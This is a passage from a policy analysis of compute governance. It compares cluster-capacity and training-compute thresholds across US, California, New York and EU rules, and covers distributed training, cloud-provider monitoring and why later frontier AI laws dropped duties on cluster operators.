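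It is less clear whether the order covered clusters used for scientific computing. Researchers use large clusters of AI chips to simulate the climate, nuclear reactions or the behaviour of molecules, often with 64-bit numbers. The order covered capacity "for training AI", so a national laboratory that never trained a model could argue that its machine was outside the definition. SB 1047 was broader and would include that machine, because it covered any cluster that "can be used for training artificial intelligence".

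In 2023, few laboratory supercomputers would have been large enough to count. A machine with 30,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^19 OP/s at 16 bits, less than a third of the threshold. With Rubin chips, 25,000 are enough, and a laboratory could buy that many as an ordinary replacement for its old machine. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any such controls. That exclusion is easier to write for ordinary data centres, most of which contain general-purpose processors, than for a laboratory whose machines are suitable for both science and AI.

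A mistaken report is a small burden on the owner if it contains only an address and a number. The government's work would also be limited. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals about 20 million H100s. If they were all in clusters exactly at the threshold, measured at 16-bit precision, there would be about 200 such clusters. The real number must be far lower, since some clusters are much larger and many chips are in smaller ones. False positives become a heavier burden when the duty grows. An owner that uses its cluster only to recommend videos has good reason to object if it must identify its customers, describe its security or answer questions about model tests.

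The table compares a cluster trigger of 10^20 OP/s with a model trigger of 10^26 operations. The last column refers to the three facts the order required from owners.

| Case | Cluster trigger | Model trigger | What the cluster report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster, no training planned | Covered | Not covered | A ceiling on future training |
| Customer conceals a large run | Owner covered | Covered, but no report arrives | The owner, who knows the customer |
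| Finished models run for the public | Covered | Use not counted | Total capacity |
| Reinforcement learning, synthetic data | Covered | Depends on what the law counts | Total capacity |
| Ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Total capacity |
| Unreleased model in heavy internal use | Covered | Training covered, use not counted | A ceiling on the number of copies |
| 10^26 operations on 10^19 OP/s | Not covered | Covered | No report |
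| Foreign model sold at home | Not covered | Covered if the duty follows sales | No report |
| Fine-tuned copy of a large model | Usually not covered | Covered if the original training counts | Usually no report |
| Distilled model | Usually not covered | Often not covered | Usually no report |
| Recommender system on a large cluster | Covered | Usually not covered | Total capacity, no sign of purpose |
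| Scientific supercomputer | Depends on the wording | Not covered | Total capacity, no sign of purpose |

### Physical evidence and developers' estimates

Capacity is easier to check than training compute because an inspector can visit the hardware. If an owner claims to have 60,000 chips, for example, the inspector can compare that figure with the site's power supply and chip invoices. Satellite images can help to find large sites, although Sastry and colleagues warn that the images do not reliably distinguish AI clusters from other data centres. The main dispute is over which numerical precision to use when calculating a cluster's speed.

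Developers calculate training compute themselves, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from records of chip use. They estimate it carefully before a run because so much money depends on it. Heim and Koessler list ease of measurement among its advantages but acknowledge that no standard method exists. They thought the exact method unimportant while the computation used in the largest runs was growing fourfold each year. But for a model close to a legal threshold, the choice of method can determine whether the developer has a duty.

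Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that outsiders can verify training compute, and they see compute providers as the obvious verifiers. But Lakeshore cannot confirm Marlow's figure from its rental records. Marlow rents 20,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days, which at full speed could perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. Marlow says that its model took 8 × 10^25, just below the order's threshold. That implies 21% utilisation, which is low but believable, particularly if Marlow also ran experiments. The invoice would be the same if the true figure was 1.3 × 10^26, at one-third utilisation.

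A record of chips and hours shows the most computation a cluster could have done, so it can disprove a claim that is too high for the hardware but not one that is too low. A developer trying to avoid a duty would give a low figure. To catch that, Lakeshore would need measurements of how hard the chips worked during the run. Heim and colleagues found that compute providers have basic technical data of this kind. But without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot verify finer details, such as the type of data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

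### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

Most of the case for regulating AI through computing power dates from 2024. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, while chips are physical objects that officials can find and count. A chip's owner can also deny others the use of it, and few companies make chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

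All of these points concern hardware, and they support a duty on cluster owners at least as well as a duty on developers. They do not show that a larger cluster is more dangerous. For that, the group relied on the importance of computation in training the most capable models. The group also argued that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough, because copies can run on little hardware and thieves would ignore the rules. Training is easier to observe because it needs many chips together.

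Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a trigger because more of it tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to increase the model's abilities and therefore its risks. None of these links is exact, so they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the government and test their models, and the test results would determine the safety measures. They also argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Cluster capacity is a cruder measure than training compute because it can predict risk only by predicting training compute. By their reasoning, the order was right to ask cluster owners for only three facts, and a capacity threshold that triggered a safety assessment would be harder to defend.

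Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticised governments' thresholds, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters because better data and training methods made up for its smaller size. She also objected that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, that the rules didn't specify how to count them, and that computation used to run a model could change its risks without counting towards the threshold. She proposed thresholds that change with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures.

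The comparison of models shows that a large training run does not guarantee a good model, but BLOOM was not a leading model when Aya appeared, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer can reach the frontier without a large run. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to thresholds' role as a first filter, which answers much of her essay. Her objections to the counting rules are stronger, and they also apply to clusters because the executive order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations it counted.

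*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10^26, with the number rising faster each year. A trigger that catches so many models needs either a large staff to handle them or a higher threshold. Faster chips will likewise push more clusters past a fixed threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a proposal for making a worldwide pause in AI training enforceable, would have experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a model matched an earlier one's performance with less computation. The proposal leaves the speed of a cluster's memory and network to later checks. Both affect how much of the cluster's theoretical speed a training run can use, but the paper describes them as too complex and variable to serve as triggers.

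A model can perform better without further training if it uses more computation to answer, either by producing many answers and choosing the best or by reasoning at length first. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The numbers are illustrative, but a cluster at the capacity threshold could do the 10^24 run in about eight hours at one-third utilisation, and no training threshold in force would cover it.

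This makes capacity more relevant to risk than it was in 2023, at least for companies that use such models at scale. Ansari's own survey of existing rules lists the executive order only by its model threshold and finds that no regime attaches a duty to the use of models. But the order's cluster duty covered machines that could serve customers, as Heim and Koessler noted in 2024, though it was not a duty on use as such. A developer that needed thousands of chips to run its 10^24 model would have had to report them once its cluster passed the cluster threshold.

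For small deployments, the cluster trigger has no such advantage. Sastry and colleagues expected regulation through computing to be less effective there, especially when anyone can download a model's weights, and Ansari describes developers compressing capable models until they run on consumer hardware. Ansari also explains that customer checks are harder to apply when models are used than when they are trained, because training customers are few and sign large contracts, whereas a company serving a finished model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many from automated programs.

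## Split clusters, resellers and what a provider can see

The arrangement between Lakeshore Compute and Marlow Labs is an easy case for a regulator because one company owns one site and rents it to a customer that signs in its own name. In practice, many developers train across several sites, rent through intermediaries or own all their machines, and each of these practices weakens a different part of the cluster trigger.

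### Training across several sites

In 2024, Heim and colleagues assumed that developers had to train a large model on chips in the same place, but the practice was already changing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and that Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although the distances are not public. The paper distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates machines at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. Policy debates often confuse the two. Power demand gives large companies a reason to distribute their training. The biggest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more.

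The usual method for splitting training across sites is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data and the sites combine their changes after every step.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run on 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Links of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second would let the sites combine their updates to the model in about a quarter of a second, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In more modest real examples, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies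 to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power.

Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in one data centre, so it would have treated Epoch AI's network as 23 clusters. SB 1047 and the BIS proposal had no location condition, so under them the network would be one cluster of about 2 × 10^22 OP/s. Each of the 23 sites would still be over the threshold by itself, since even the smallest, at 300 megawatts, would hold about 110,000 Blackwell chips with a capacity of 2.8 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits. Officials would receive 23 reports under the order, but nothing in them would show that the sites worked together.

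### Training over slow links

The network condition in all three definitions assumes that machines need fast links to train a model together. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces that need by having each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a team at Google in which the sites also don't have to wait for each other. The system used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and with eight groups of chips it matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

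Such bandwidth savings do not take very large sites outside the definitions. If Epoch AI's hypothetical network needed only a hundredth of the bandwidth, its links would still carry 60 terabits per second, 200 times the BIS minimum. Sites fail the network condition when they are much smaller or exchange data over the ordinary internet.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they believe is the largest training run over the internet. Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Blackwell chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model. They repeatedly trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters. The Covenant-72B test assumed upload speeds of 110 megabits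 per second, about 900 times slower than the order's minimum.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2 70B. It did worse on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but is little evidence about the current frontier. By the standard formula of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the order's model threshold. If each of the 20 contributors had only the minimum eight chips, their combined capacity was about 4 × 10^17 OP/s at 16 bits. Neither trigger would have covered the project even if all the machines had been in one place.

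The run does, however, show that it could be hard to tell who would have to report a larger one. The order required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, and a blockchain-based system scored their work and selected what to include. No one possessed the whole network. Kryś and colleagues note that fully decentralised systems would also have no obvious point where an authority could stop them, so there would be no operator to carry out a shutdown duty like SB 1047's.

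The table shows how the definitions would treat sites with different connections, if the machines together had enough capacity.

| Arrangement | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 and BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Several buildings on one campus, fast links | Depends on the meaning of "data center" | One cluster |
| Distant sites joined by dedicated fibre | Separate clusters | One cluster |
| Distant sites on ordinary internet connections | Separate clusters | Separate clusters |

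It is uncertain how large internet training will become. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the biggest completed runs used about a thousandth as much computation as training xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project was Folding@home, which simulated proteins, and Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

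Training on scattered machines also wastes computation. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and that training across 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single cluster. The Google team found no such loss with eight groups, so the loss may shrink as the methods improve.

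In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed current and proposed training thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though losses would grow with the size of the run. Rahman works at MIRI, which favours strict limits on AI training, and his simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews the literature and similarly warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically within a decade. Epoch AI's doubts about the supply of chips are the best reason to think this will take longer, but they apply less to a state, which could buy the chips, than to volunteers.

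### Resellers, subsidiaries and companies with no customers

Suppose Marlow rents its 20,000 chips through a broker. Lakeshore knows how many chips are running and from which addresses people connect to them, but it has only the broker's name and bank account. Section 22604 of SB 1047 required only the operator of a cluster to screen customers. A broker that operated no cluster would have had no duty under that section, even though only the broker had dealt with Marlow. The 2026 export rule addresses this by requiring providers to check who is behind the direct customer.

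Subsidiaries complicate both a provider's reporting and its screening of customers. If Lakeshore held its Ohio chips through two companies, the machines would still form one cluster, because the definition depends on how they are linked. But each company would possess only part of the cluster, and the order did not specify which should report. When screening customers, Lakeshore could add up the computing use of two Marlow subsidiaries only if it knew they had the same parent. Egan and Heim's requirement to identify anyone owning at least 25% of a customer would usually reveal this. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the ultimate owner.

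Using several providers is ordinary business, as Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google show, but it makes the records harder to interpret. If Marlow does half of a 1.3 × 10^26 run with Lakeshore and half with another company, each provider records 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the model threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed available to a customer as well as the total operations. At one-third utilisation, Marlow's 5 × 10^19 OP/s would pass 10^26 operations in about 70 days, which gives a provider enough reason to ask about its plans even if the contract is shorter.

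Somebody has to combine the records to see the whole run. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a divided run from the volume of data that machines exchange and the addresses they contact, but only if the providers share information. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Competing cloud companies have little commercial reason to tell each other about their largest clients, so a government office that received reports from all of them would probably be better at combining the records.

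Customer screening is least useful when a company owns the machines it trains on, because there is no contract, no invoice, and no outside firm that could refuse service. Even if the law counts such a company as its own compute provider, as Heim and colleagues propose, its checks on its own identity and intentions are not independent. SB 1047's screening duty would have required almost nothing of an operator without customers. The order's reporting duty works better here because the cluster's owner is also the developer and can answer questions about both the cluster and the training.

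### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold information about customers and their use of the machines. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims, such as the size of a training run. As enforcers, they would restrict or end a customer's access. The first two roles largely extend what cloud companies already do, while the other two depend on how much a provider can learn about its customers' workloads.

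| Kind of data | What it can show | Availability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, connection addresses | Who appears to be the customer | Providers collect it, but customers can falsify much of it |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours | The most computation the customer could have done | Providers collect it for billing, and it is very hard to falsify |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether machines are working on one job | Providers collect it for maintenance |
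| Activity of each chip and its memory | The kind of work and the computation actually done | Some providers collect it |
| Code and training data | What the work is for | Providers ordinarily do not look |

Marlow's invoice would give a dependable figure of 43.2 million chip-hours on Blackwell chips, but it would not show what the chips were doing. The size of a customer's request is some evidence of its purpose. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected that a customer asking for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

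Technical data further narrows down what a customer could be running. A large training run should keep its chips steadily busy and send traffic between them in recognisable patterns. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected such data to improve their services.

Researchers have tested whether software can recognise jobs from this kind of data. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was right 95% of the time on a public data set of more than 3,000 jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sorted AI jobs into ten neural network designs, which is a different task from telling a frontier training run from a service for the public. Other studies reached similar accuracy on different jobs, some using only electricity measurements. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on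 a narrow range of hardware, and nobody tried to disguise them.

Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider's customers run 10,000 jobs a month, ten of which are large training runs. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the others, the provider would have to investigate about 500 false alarms alongside the ten real cases. If the provider first discarded all small jobs and 60 remained, including the ten, there would be only two or three false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the few customers whose hardware is large enough for such runs, asking them to declare what they are doing, and using the classifier to check their answers.

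Training over slow links would make that check less reliable. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged data only about once every 21 minutes, and a provider hosting one of them would have run a tiny part of the training. The work would have looked to that provider like a small customer training its own model.

Privacy limits how closely providers should monitor their customers. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to inspect a customer's code and data directly, and note that cloud companies ordinarily promise not to. They also warn that detailed measurements from individual servers might reveal something about the data. Their main answer to privacy concerns is that frontier customers are a small number of companies, whereas European data-protection law mostly protects individuals. That is a reasonable answer on personal privacy, but it doesn't address commercial secrecy. Some providers,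 such as Google, build models that compete with their customers', and requiring them to study those customers' training runs would give them a reason to collect the information a competitor would most want.

Customers might instead prove particular facts without handing over their data. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can produce evidence of what the chip ran. In principle, developers could use it to show how much computation a run took or that they had carried out a safety test. Heim and colleagues describe these methods as unproven in commercial use. A published technique for verifying training data also required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

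### Much lower thresholds

One response is to set the threshold so low that splitting a cluster no longer helps. MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement, as Rahman describes it, would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would ban initial training above 10^24 operations and fine-tuning above 10^23, and allow initial training between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring.

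The European Union already has a register whose threshold falls between this one and the American one, though it serves environmental policy. Heim and colleagues note that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have to report their energy performance, including installed power and data traffic. The table converts the three thresholds into H100s, using 16-bit speeds without sparsity and 700 watts per chip. The European row is an upper estimate, because the rest of each server also uses power. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at each threshold, running at one-third utilisation, would take to reach the draft agreement's ban.

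| Register | H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | about 101,000 | 71 megawatts | about 8 hours |
| EU energy reporting | about 700 | 0.5 megawatts | about 7 weeks |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 16 | 11 kilowatts | about 6 years |

The last column explains the choice of 16. A single site outside the draft's register could not reach the banned amount in a useful amount of time, so a violator would have to coordinate many sites. The order's threshold does not create this obstacle for models of this size, because an unregistered cluster could finish such a run overnight.

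The drawback of the lower threshold is that it covers many more owners. One cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips has the capacity of about 180 H100s, so a university department with a single cabinet would have about eleven times the threshold capacity. Dividing the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents into clusters of 16 gives a ceiling of 1.25 million sites, compared with about 200 at the order's threshold. The real number would be far smaller, but officials would still have to deal with thousands of laboratories and small businesses. The lower threshold would also undo Heim and colleagues' defence on privacy, which depends on covering only a few very large customers.

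Critics disagree about whether the threshold is too low or too high. Rahman's simulation used the 16-chip limit, and he concluded that low-communication training had made that limit insufficient. He recommends adding a memory threshold, because a site's total memory limits the size of the model it can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues had rejected memory speed as a trigger because it was too complicated, but the amount of memory is listed on a chip's specification sheet and is as easy to add up as operations per second.

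Kryś and colleagues doubt that governments need to act against decentralised training if it stays well behind the frontier and societies can build defences in the meantime. They also see benefits in it, such as letting people train models on private data that never leaves their own machines and reducing the power of the largest companies. These objections are strongest when a government only wants to know about frontier models, since a 16-chip register would be grossly disproportionate to that aim. MIRI, however, wants to stop training at a hundredth of the order's model threshold, and no register of very large clusters could verify a limit that low.

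### Tracking chips and finding sites

A government could also track the chips, wherever their owners install them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry of AI chips, a record of each change of ownership, identity checks on buyers, verification of where the chips are after sale, and limits on production. They compare the scheme to tax collection, in which some money is withheld in advance and auditors look for the rest. The scheme could enforce any training ceiling, and they mention 10^25 operations as an example from regulatory proposals. They accept that some parts, particularly changes to the hardware, are not ready for use.

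Tracking chips works better than defining clusters when developers spread training across sites. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers connect their chips but do not reduce the number they need, and Epoch AI estimates that training across sites needs more. Controls on network equipment are a weaker option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues consider them increasingly questionable, since large runs can now use a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines. Kryś and colleagues still see value in controlling the fast links inside a server, which low-communication methods do not replace.

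The registry would have to include nearly all chips. If it missed 5% of the world's chips, about 1 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. At one-third utilisation, they could perform about 10^28 operations in a year, enough to train a hundred models at the order's threshold. Even if dispersal made the chips six times less efficient, they could still train about 17. Chips sold before the registry began would be the hardest to find, and there are already a great many of them.

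Electricity use and satellite images can help find the largest clusters. Rahman considers frontier data centres too large to hide because of their buildings and power consumption, and a government could look for them through the electricity grid and from the air without the owner's cooperation. This costs less than inspecting thousands of sites, and it provides a check on companies that own their clusters and have no cloud provider to report them. But images alone do not reliably identify AI clusters, as Sastry and colleagues warned, and neither method works for small sites. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a home electric-car charger, and Rahman concludes that inspectors would have to rely on network monitoring and visits for sites below the registration line.

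His May 2026 paper combines a register of clusters with chip tracking, whistleblower protection and forensic accounting (searching financial records for unexplained purchases) to verify an agreed limit on AI training. He adds that inspectors who found a small site might be unable to prove that it had taken part in a larger run. A register eases that problem because having unregistered chips above the threshold is itself a violation, which inspectors can prove by counting the chips.

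## Why later frontier AI laws left clusters out

Lawmakers were dropping clusters from their rules while researchers were proposing increasingly detailed registers of chips. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and less than four months later a new president revoked Executive Order 14110. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and the European Union have adopted place their duties on developers. The veto message and the legislative papers explain many of the differences between SB 1047 and its successor, but not why the successor left out clusters, so most of the reasons below are inferences, some much stronger than others.

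### The veto and the revocation

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The technology industry had lobbied intensely over the bill, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions companies that provide computing power only once, in a sentence describing whom the bill covered. He did not object to customer screening or to the threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

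He objected to the thresholds for models, writing that a rule based on a model's cost and training compute would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Little of Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 applies to cluster operators. The bill required an operator to screen only customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, so a customer training a small but dangerous model would have escaped notice. That is a reason to screen more customers. His point about high-risk settings is an even weaker objection to screening, because operators would have had to ask for each screened customer's business purpose, which is some of the information about use that he wanted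 the law to consider.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In another order three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. BIS had proposed the quarterly reports four months earlier and had finished collecting comments in October.

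The revocation did not by itself make the proposal unlawful. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal rested principally on the executive order and the Defense Production Act. The Act was still in force, and BIS uses it to survey other industries without any special presidential order. BIS therefore still had the power to collect reports on clusters, though it was no longer instructed to. In February 2026, the online tracker showed no final version of either this proposal or the cloud proposal. BIS is very unlikely to have finished a rule whose purpose the new administration had rejected, so the proposal probably lapsed without a formal decision.

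Newsom barely mentioned cluster triggers when he vetoed the bill, and Trump revoked the whole order, including its parts on housing, hiring and civil rights, so neither decision was a judgment on cluster triggers.

The federal government remained interested in large quantities of chips. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration that capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the weights of models above a training-compute threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would also rescind that rule. The capacity threshold in BIS's later rule on remote access to chips is also part of export controls, and is meant to limit foreign access to chips, not to make models trained in the United States safer.

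### What the later laws cover

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the act the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states.

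*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from Georgetown University's AGORA collection of AI laws, defines twelve terms but not "computing cluster", which SB 1047 had defined. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are large frontier developers and have more duties.

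A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, and must tell the office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

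New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. They bring the Act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

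The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version adopts California's definition of covered models. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a $500 million revenue requirement replaced the earlier test based on computing costs. The codified law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026) has ten section headings, including transparency, reporting, violations and disclosure by large frontier developers. None of the headings mentions clusters, cloud companies or their customers.

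The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the computing resources and time used for training. These duties don't apply to a company that only rents out the machines.

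| Law | Training-compute trigger | Other trigger | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | For operators, a cluster of at least 10^20 OP/s | Developers and cluster operators |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Developers |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Developers |
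| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Developers |

Suppose Lakeshore Compute, the invented chip-rental company, and its customer Marlow Labs are both in California. Marlow has revenue of $40 million and trains a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations on 20,000 rented chips. Under SB 1047, Lakeshore would have had to identify Marlow, ask about its intentions and keep the answers for seven years. Under SB 53, Lakeshore has no duties. Marlow becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but it needn't notify the state that it has begun. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, because its revenue is too low.

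SB 53 covers some of the activity that a threshold on the initial training run would miss. It counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, and it requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use internally but never release. A legislator could reasonably have thought these provisions made a cluster trigger less necessary. But they don't provide the early warning that a cluster trigger would, and they give the state no independent source of information about who is training models.

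### CalCompute without the screening

SB 53 kept one part of SB 1047 that concerned computing clusters: CalCompute, a planned public cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups that could not afford large amounts of computing power. An early version of SB 1047 would have had consultants plan it. The version that Newsom vetoed would have had a consortium develop a framework instead, and SB 53 does the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the cluster as established at the University of California, which overstates how far the plan has gone. During the debate on SB 1047, Wiener had already agreed to place CalCompute in the state's university system.

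California therefore has a process for deciding who may use a public cluster it has yet to build, but no rule on who may rent the large private ones. CalCompute offers something to universities and start-ups at the state's expense, while the screening rule would have imposed costs on cloud companies and offered them nothing. This difference probably explains why CalCompute survived the veto and screening did not, though nobody seems to have given it as the reason.

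### Passing a bill after the veto

The best-documented explanation is that legislators narrowed their bills to transparency so that a governor would sign them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 dropped these provisions along with customer screening. Its findings state that the Legislature intends "to create more transparency", and its remaining duties mostly require developers to publish, report and tell the truth about their own practices.

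In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. MultiState notes that the final law doesn't require outside audits and lowers the fines. These changes can't explain the missing cluster trigger, because the bill's original thresholds already applied to models. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments also copies California's statement of intent almost word for word, including the remark that collective safety depends partly on frontier developers taking due care. Once New York's lawmakers had decided to copy California, they were unlikely to include anything California had left out.

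SB 53 began without customer-screening duties, so no one had to cut them. Wiener's February 2025 version contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. The transparency duties came later, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a Senate analysis, records that amendments of 5 September 2025 put the Act into its final form. Wiener had started with the least controversial parts of SB 1047 and then added provisions he could defend. To include screening, someone would have had to argue for adding it to a bill whose predecessor had just failed.

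The sponsors seem to have accepted the omission. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, by then called Encode, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. Their support suggests that they would rather have a narrower law than insist on customer screening, though it doesn't show that they thought screening unnecessary.

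The narrowing of later laws to transparency explains the loss of SB 1047's screening section better than it explains the absence of any duty on clusters. Screening would have required operators to question customers, assess their intentions and prepare to cut them off, which goes well beyond transparency. But a transparency law could easily have included a duty to report the three facts that the executive order required from cluster owners. If narrowing were the only reason, some legislator might have been expected to propose such a duty.

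### What opponents objected to

The record contains little evidence that opposition from cloud companies explains the omission. The California Legislature's June 2024 committee analysis lists nineteen organisations opposed to SB 1047 and two more that opposed it unless amended. Several represent the technology industry, including CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, and the software association BSA. Most represent businesses in general, and one represents companies that supply traffic barricades.

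The opponents quoted in the analysis objected to the duties on developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, complained of vague or technically infeasible requirements, possible criminal liability, and responsibility for harm others might do with a model. It pointed out that a developer would have had to decide whether a model lacked dangerous abilities before training it, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The quoted passages contain no objections to customer screening. The committee chose the passages, so the full letters may have included complaints about it, but it was evidently not one of the opponents' main arguments.

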